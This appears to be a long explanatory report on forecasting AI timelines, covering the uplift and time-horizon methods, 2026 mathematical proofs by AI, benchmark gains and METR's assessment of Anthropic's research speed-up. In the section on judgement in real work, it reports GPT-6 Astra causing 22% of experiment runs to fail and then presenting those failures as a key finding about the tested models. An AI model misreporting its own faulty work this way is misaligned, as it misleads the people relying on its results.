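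The doubling time might not stay at 3.6 months, however. Someone who can manage a month-long project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one, and if the same is true of AI, successive doublings should get quicker. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach one year in 16 months instead of 20. All the remaining doublings together would take 36 months (3.6 divided by 0.1), so the horizon would become unlimited by late 2029, which would never happen with a constant doubling time.

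Lifland and colleagues aren't sure that any finite horizon is enough for an AC, so people who agree on every measurement can still give wildly different dates, depending on how they expect the curve to bend. The group calls this a huge weakness, although in April it still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence on coding automation.

### The uplift method

In August 2026 the group switched its preference to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

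months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives Lifland and colleagues' date of May 2028.

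All three inputs are debatable. The figure for today's uplift is a compromise between very different estimates. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research work, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

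The doubling time comes mostly from the Anthropic surveys. Employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every two months. But the second survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The group estimated when a model that good would have arrived if progress had stayed on trend, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

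Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't distort the doubling time if they overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both surveys, because the ratio between the surveys stays the same. The doubling time would be distorted if employees had become more enthusiastic between the two surveys.

Changing the first two inputs while keeping the AC at 20x gives a wide range of dates:

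| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 3.5 months | 23 months | July 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The uplift needed for an AC matters much less. Using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date. This is one reason the group prefers uplift to time horizons, for which the value needed for an AC could be one year, three years or unlimited. The other reason is that uplift minus 1 should stay closer to a steady exponential for most of the way, so the forecast depends less on how the curve bends. The problem with using uplift is now the starting value. Published estimates of today's uplift range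 from 1.04x to 4x, and the resulting AC dates are more than two and a half years apart.

In the full model, unlike the simple calculation, automation speeds up research, and the doubling time shortens as AI takes over most of the coding tasks. The full model also accounts for changes in the supply of chips and researchers. The forecaster specifies how fast uplift is rising today, rather than the uplift at AC, and the model calculates how much effective compute an AC needs.

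### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August. Lifland and colleagues extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company with an AC would have. Because they tie revenue to ability instead of time, the forecast changes if companies build fewer data centres or AI speeds up research.

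Revenue is easy to measure but, as with Erdil's forecast, only loosely related to ability. A company can raise it by charging more or by moving chips from research to serving customers. The group expected growth to slow soon, so it assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold. Growth seems to have slowed since then. In a November interview, Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

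With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave almost the same date for an AC, which he took as some reason for more confidence. He says he chose the inputs before calculating any results, but the group admits that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Because he chose the inputs for all three anchors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three people had each applied one independently.

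The authors used the same model and had much the same information, but their own forecasts differed much more than the results of the different methods did. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% sure of an AC were even further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

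### The November estimates

Three months later the same group was forecasting an SAR in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would historically have been. This is a larger effect than making the staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

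The group then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity occurs | Some time in 2027 |
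| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

To get the February date, the group ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 4% of runs would qualify. In a typical qualifying run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it had relatively little left to learn.

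Some independent evidence supports research taste at that level. Halstead mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. But when a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the observation assumes that both are right and that the inputs simply took unlikely values. The group also tried requiring the surviving runs to show a speed-up of just 1.2x in May. This pushed the date later because it ruled out many of the runs in which uplift was growing fastest.

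The straight-line method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent speed. It leaves out any further acceleration from better AI, so its forecast of an SAR in 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. However, the recent speed may not last. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in computing power for experiments probably explains part of the recent acceleration, and a company can't expand its computing power indefinitely.

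Oddly, the estimate from uplift per ECI point is earlier if Anthropic employees' older reports were too optimistic. If all their reports are accurate, the estimate is December 2027. If AI was providing no meaningful help a year ago, it is July 2027, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months, which makes the recent trend steeper.

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but they are far from independent. At least four of the methods use either METR's estimate for Anthropic or Anthropic's own data, so a mistake about Anthropic would shift most of the dates in the same direction. The latest date comes from the method with the least modelling, which extrapolates from what employees say about their own productivity. The group thinks progress will probably be faster than a plain exponential, but also that the employees may be too optimistic, and these errors would partly cancel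 out.

### Errors in the model

The group has found mistakes in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current model, gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did. A significant part of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The size of this same speedup surprised the group in November.

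Two corrections in August made the forecasts slower. The forecasting model had applied each software improvement immediately, but a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from the improvement. Including that delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The other mistake was the group's assumption, made to keep the simulation simple, that AI was not yet speeding up research. Suppose effective compute is growing by 12 units a year with AI's help, but the model uses 10, the rate without it. If the time horizon doubles three times a year, each doubling takes 4 units, but the model's estimate is 3.3. The simulation of the future does include AI's help, so effective compute grows by 12 units a year and the time horizon doubles 3.6 times a year instead of three. Every date that depends on the trend therefore comes out too early.

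The model still leaves out some factors its authors consider important. It assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, which Lifland suspects is too optimistic where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which would shorten the later stages. In August Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, moving its median for a superhuman coder from late 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

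In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032, several years later than the other forecasts. Kwa made this forecast before the events that changed the others, so the model's simplicity may not explain the whole gap.

In November the forecasters changed both the inputs and the structure of their model to try to work out why it had so badly failed to anticipate the speed-up, but they reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the new calculations might contain errors too, though they thought it very unlikely that any error would change the main result. But the February 2027 estimate still comes from the same model, after filtering out the runs that didn't match the speed-up.

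## Whether one model gains many abilities together

The forecasts of a TED-AI before 2028 depend on a system good at AI research soon becoming good at nearly everything else. That would take less time if one general model gains most abilities together than if each ability needs its own data and engineering. In 2026 the best models improved on almost every test at once, but by very unequal amounts, and their performance on work that needs judgement lagged behind.

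### Why abilities might rise together

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, including proofs, recipes, court rulings and quarrels between friends. Predicting the next line takes some logic in a proof and some understanding of people in a quarrel. A developer who makes the model better at prediction therefore improves many abilities at once, without targeting any of them.

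Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because answers are easy to check. The model may also learn strategies that help with other kinds of tasks, such as splitting a problem into cases or giving up on a bad approach. Researchers call this carry-over "transfer".

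Noam Brown of OpenAI told Patel that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. If he is right, these benchmarks probably have a lot in common. But Brown was only describing reasoning benchmarks, which are mostly tasks that a program can mark.

### Why they might not

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A computer can grade a proof in hours or a program in seconds, but nobody has a cheap and reliable way to grade the quality of a research question or the tact of a message to an angry client. Abilities like these can improve only through pretraining or transfer, unless a company pays experts to judge the attempts.

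Companies also train models in the skills they want to sell. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments". When an office skill improves between two versions, an outsider can't tell whether it improved along with the model's other abilities or because the company trained for it specifically.

A model's abilities can all improve with each version while the gaps between them grow. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale, and a model starts at 60 in mathematics and 20 in research judgement. Each new version gains 10 points in both from general improvements, and another 20 in mathematics because its developer trains for it. After three versions the model scores 150 in mathematics and 50 in judgement, so the gap has grown from 40 points to 100. When the weaker ability reaches human level depends on how much general improvements add to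 it. At 10 points per version, judgement gets there with the eighth version. At 20 points it would get there with the fourth, and if general improvements added nothing to judgement, it never would.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a finite answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the question was one of six still open from the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000.

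OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from an effort to solve several problems at once. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and started their agents on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The proof was found by a model that was stronger than GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI had not released. Astra, which OpenAI sells for office work and programming, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it.

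Several other famous problems were solved in the following weeks. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published in October, describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of the prime numbers, followed in November.

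*OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) covers a computer-checked proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version of the proof is 1,147 pages long. Anthropic then published a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits this proof to a Claude model.

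Some of these models are clearly general. GPT-6 Astra checked the Navier–Stokes proof and helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It also fills in forms and drafts legal documents, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Astra's range of abilities counts against the view that engineers must build a separate system to master each field.

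Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't show that gains there carry over to other abilities. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) traces that progress from models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, through a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to a Millennium problem in 2026. Patel accepts that the gains are concentrated in the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. No other ability has improved as fast, except perhaps programming.

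People also supplied some of the ideas. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof uses forcing, an approach developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two other mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had just solved a related problem on the Euler equations, widely regarded as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem independently by totally different means. If Buckmaster is right, a person decided where to look for the proof, which was one of the most important choices.

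### Proof and the rest of mathematics

In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that automating proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over in the twentieth century. Software has since taken over most routine algebra. Proof is next, but Ord ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above it.

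Asking questions is hard because there are so many possible ones. With 50 symbols, there are 50⁸⁰ possible 80-character lines, or about 10¹³⁶, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Most of these lines are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to search. Ord concludes that even a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would not find an interesting problem by trying every line. It would have to go almost straight to the important questions, as good mathematicians do.

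Ord also measures how much of a theorem is already in the question. If a yes-or-no conjecture takes 400 bits to write down, the question supplies 399 of them and the answer supplies one. This shows that questions have content, but it measures length rather than difficulty. For example, finding the one-bit answer to the Navier–Stokes question took 130 billion tokens.

The argument for new fields rests on historical examples. Probability theory needed no advanced mathematics, and the ancient Greeks could have invented it, but nobody did until the seventeenth century. Ord thinks someone could have explained curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon.

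Ord wrote this two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the autumn's results don't undermine Ord's argument. People had posed all of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis as long ago as 1859. But this is weak evidence that AI can't pose good questions, because OpenAI directed its agents at famous problems and gave them little reason to look for new ones. Ord claims only that there is very little evidence either way. Without a good benchmark for asking questions, there is also no good reward to train on, so a model would have this skill only if it developed as a by-product of pretraining or of learning to prove things.

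### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence that models are improving outside mathematics and programming comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how well a system handles something new. The system enters small game-like environments it hasn't seen before, works out how they behave, and solves them level by level. Its score also depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. At launch, people could solve every environment, and the foundation reported that the leading AI models scored under 1%.

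*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup by November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

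A setup is the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. OpenAI says its setup changes two settings to match real use better and doesn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra's score differed by 30 points between setups. If a system includes its built-in tools, as the DeepMind group proposes, the higher score is the right one for customers who get the same setup. The difference also means that a system can look far behind people in some ability mainly because of its surrounding software, which may be quick to fix.

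Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which covers learning, planning and exploration, rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months. That is hard to reconcile with the view that each of these abilities needs decades of work. However, a program can score these games, so a developer can build thousands of similar ones and train on them, even if the test environments stay private. The result is good evidence that AI can master an unfamiliar kind of checkable task very quickly, but much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check.

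### Uneven gains within one model

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every ability test for which OpenAI reports both scores, but the gains were uneven, and some were very small.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading sheet music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
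| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and a model near the top of a scale has little room to improve. But lack of room doesn't explain why Astra gained only 0.4 points in the life sciences, where 40% of the marks were still available. The score for reading sheet music jumped, although few customers can have been asking for that ability. The jump might have come from better vision in general, but it might equally have come from training on sheet music.

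In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee calculates versions of the ECI for single subjects. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The index had been rising by 15 points a year, so if the two scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap is about five months of progress, far less than the decades the slow view expects between a system's strongest and weakest abilities.

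The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Code is among the easiest work to check, so ease of checking can't be the only reason that models are better at some kinds of work than others. Companies also make different choices about which abilities to train.

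All of these comparisons are between subjects that have benchmarks. A profile across the ten faculties would show much more, but Burnell and colleagues illustrated theirs with three invented systems, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a current model. The closest result comes from a different scheme. According to a reader's comment under an Epoch AI post, GPT-5 scored 57–58% on a set of tests covering ten cognitive domains, about 24% when the scoring penalised uneven profiles, and had a 1.7% success rate on real freelance projects. GPT-5 is several generations old, so these figures mainly show how far a system's average score can exceed what it can do in a job.

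### Judgement in real work

Epoch AI tried to measure that difference by testing models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

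Epoch staff graded the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier criteria first. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

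The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart with too much information to read, while a human designer's version was clean and simple. But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

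Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in the November round, again, none of the six models met the employee standard, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to improve by judging its own work.

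Comparing the two rounds is more informative than looking at either alone. The October ECI scores come from Mantell and Stewart, and Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* for November.

| Model | ECI | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

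Both companies' models gained several points in general ability within weeks. Anthropic's also improved by 17 percentage points on real work, while OpenAI's didn't improve. If the two rounds are comparable, higher benchmark scores don't always bring better judgement, but judgement can improve very quickly. Eleven tasks are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and Epoch can't see what each company trained for.

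AI's success rate on freelance projects has risen quickly from a very low start. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from its Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether an AI's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them when the index was first published, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. A sixfold rise across such varied work is what we would expect if improvement in one ability carried over to others, although the newer results also used better software around the models.

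In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe and are no longer simple mistakes or made-up facts. His definition excludes physical work and dealing with people, so a system could meet it while two of the ten faculties, perception and social cognition, are still well below human level in many settings.

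### Long games, robots and memory

Epoch AI's test with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* requires a model to plan over many steps, click on the right things, and play for long stretches without help. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

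The game is nearly ten years old, and models were trained on a lot of writing about it, so Epoch repeated the test with the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. The sequel is easier than the original at that level, but the result suggests that much of the models' skill doesn't come from memorized advice. Models are now far better than beginners at long-range planning in games, but still far worse than the best players.

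Robotics is the clearest case of an ability lagging behind the others. Even the laundry-folding robots that Erdil forecasts for 2027 have yet to arrive. The training that enables a model to prove theorems about fluids evidently doesn't also enable it to control a hand.

Memory has improved more than learning. On a test that hides eight similar items in a text of up to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. OpenAI has also added an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. The feature helps Astra remember why a repair failed last week, but it isn't learning on the job. One of the more important open questions is whether good enough notes can substitute for that kind of learning.

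### Whether a lopsided system could automate AI research

Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. He argues that this uneven skill should matter even more in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Testing a long list of training methods could be enormously valuable even if nobody understood why the successful ones worked, whereas testing a long list of conjectures at random adds little to mathematics.

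The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it was published in 2017. He thinks so because many already saw attention, its central component, as a way to pass information across long texts and to run training in parallel. If important advances are often combinations of known ideas, a very persistent system with wide knowledge might find them quickly.

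The example depends on hindsight, because somebody first has to find out which combination of ideas works. With 50 promising ideas, there are 19,600 ways to combine three of them. Testing them all would cost about $20 million at $1,000 per test, which a leading AI company could easily afford, but about $20 billion at $1 million per test. Patel's argument is strong where small experiments are reliable, but weak where improvements show up only at large scale, as Erdil argues they do.

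Mathematics has a big advantage over AI research here. The 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, and the agents needed no laboratory or training runs. Lean could then check whether the proof was correct. An AI experiment produces a number that a researcher still has to interpret. GPT-6 Astra misread its own faulty experiment at Epoch, and that kind of error would send an automated research programme in the wrong direction.

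Patel is probably right that a large part of AI research has checkable results, including making training cheaper and code faster, and that a system with uneven abilities could automate much of that part. The argument is less convincing for choosing what to measure and interpreting surprising results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't yet. But a company wouldn't need to wait for a balanced system if its own researchers supplied the missing judgement, so uneven ability is a much weaker objection to a rapid speed-up in AI research than to a TED-AI.

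### What would settle the question

A developer could measure transfer directly by taking two copies of a model and training one of them further on proofs and programs alone. People would then grade both copies, without knowing which was which, on tasks that neither had been trained for, such as planning a study or calming an unhappy client. In the example with mathematics and judgement, this would show whether judgement gains 20 points per version, 10 or none. The developer would need to repeat the test with models of several sizes, because transfer might appear only in large ones.

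Companies seldom disclose what they train on, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. Transfer between abilities would be the most likely explanation if models from several companies with different priorities reached human level in robotics or research judgement soon after they did in mathematics. If performance on hand-graded work stayed near its present level for two or three years while benchmark scores kept rising, it would be more accurate to say that models catch up one ability at a time.

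Ord's missing benchmark would also help. Mathematicians could rate questions from AI and from colleagues without knowing the source, then record which ones people were still working on a year later. No company has an automatic reward for asking questions that last, so a good result would be hard to attribute to targeted training.

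## How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR's best estimate, a rough one, is that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But AI agents did badly when researchers gave them a whole research question to answer on their own.

A speed-up figure can describe how much faster people work or how much faster the models improve. The second number is usually smaller because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. A staff estimate that they work 4x faster can therefore be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress.

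### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate of a doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The data covered benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI usage, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

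METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how many benchmark tasks are easy or hard, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up.

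When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure reflects Anthropic's progress less accurately than the original estimate.

Newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate.

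Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's share, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

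If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for half of the increase, that factor falls to 1.2.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. More computing power for experiments could still explain part of it, as Tadepalli suggested. METR also thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

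### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Readers can therefore see why the benchmark scores are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't see everything that led METR to its estimates of about 2 and of 80% for AI's share.

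Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else who saw it might have reached a different figure.

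METR also disclosed some possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from appearing to progress quickly, but a doubling would cross a threshold in its own safety policy.

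According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

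### What the companies report

In April 2026, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the speed of AI research. In its August risk report, it described research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was also less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed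 the company's early warning threshold. The phrase "not yet by a factor of two" was technically consistent with the private estimate, but gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to that figure.

According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and in May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

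Helping with programming is different from leading a research project. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. This implies that people still lead most of it today.

OpenAI's data about its own staff are less impressive than Anthropic's coding figures. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tests, which are easier to check. This fits Naam's calculation that the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI are far shorter than benchmark scores suggest.

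### Why people misjudge their own speed

People who use AI are poor judges of how much time it saves them. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked on real programming issues. METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic. AI has also become much better since the experiment. But the result shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up at all, and today's staff estimates depend on the same kind of judgment.

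METR found it hard to repeat the experiment because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. For the same reason, it thought its later estimate of a 1.04x to 1.2x speed-up was too low. Engineers and researchers reported a speed-up of around 2x in a METR survey. In May 2026, METR described such surveys as useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

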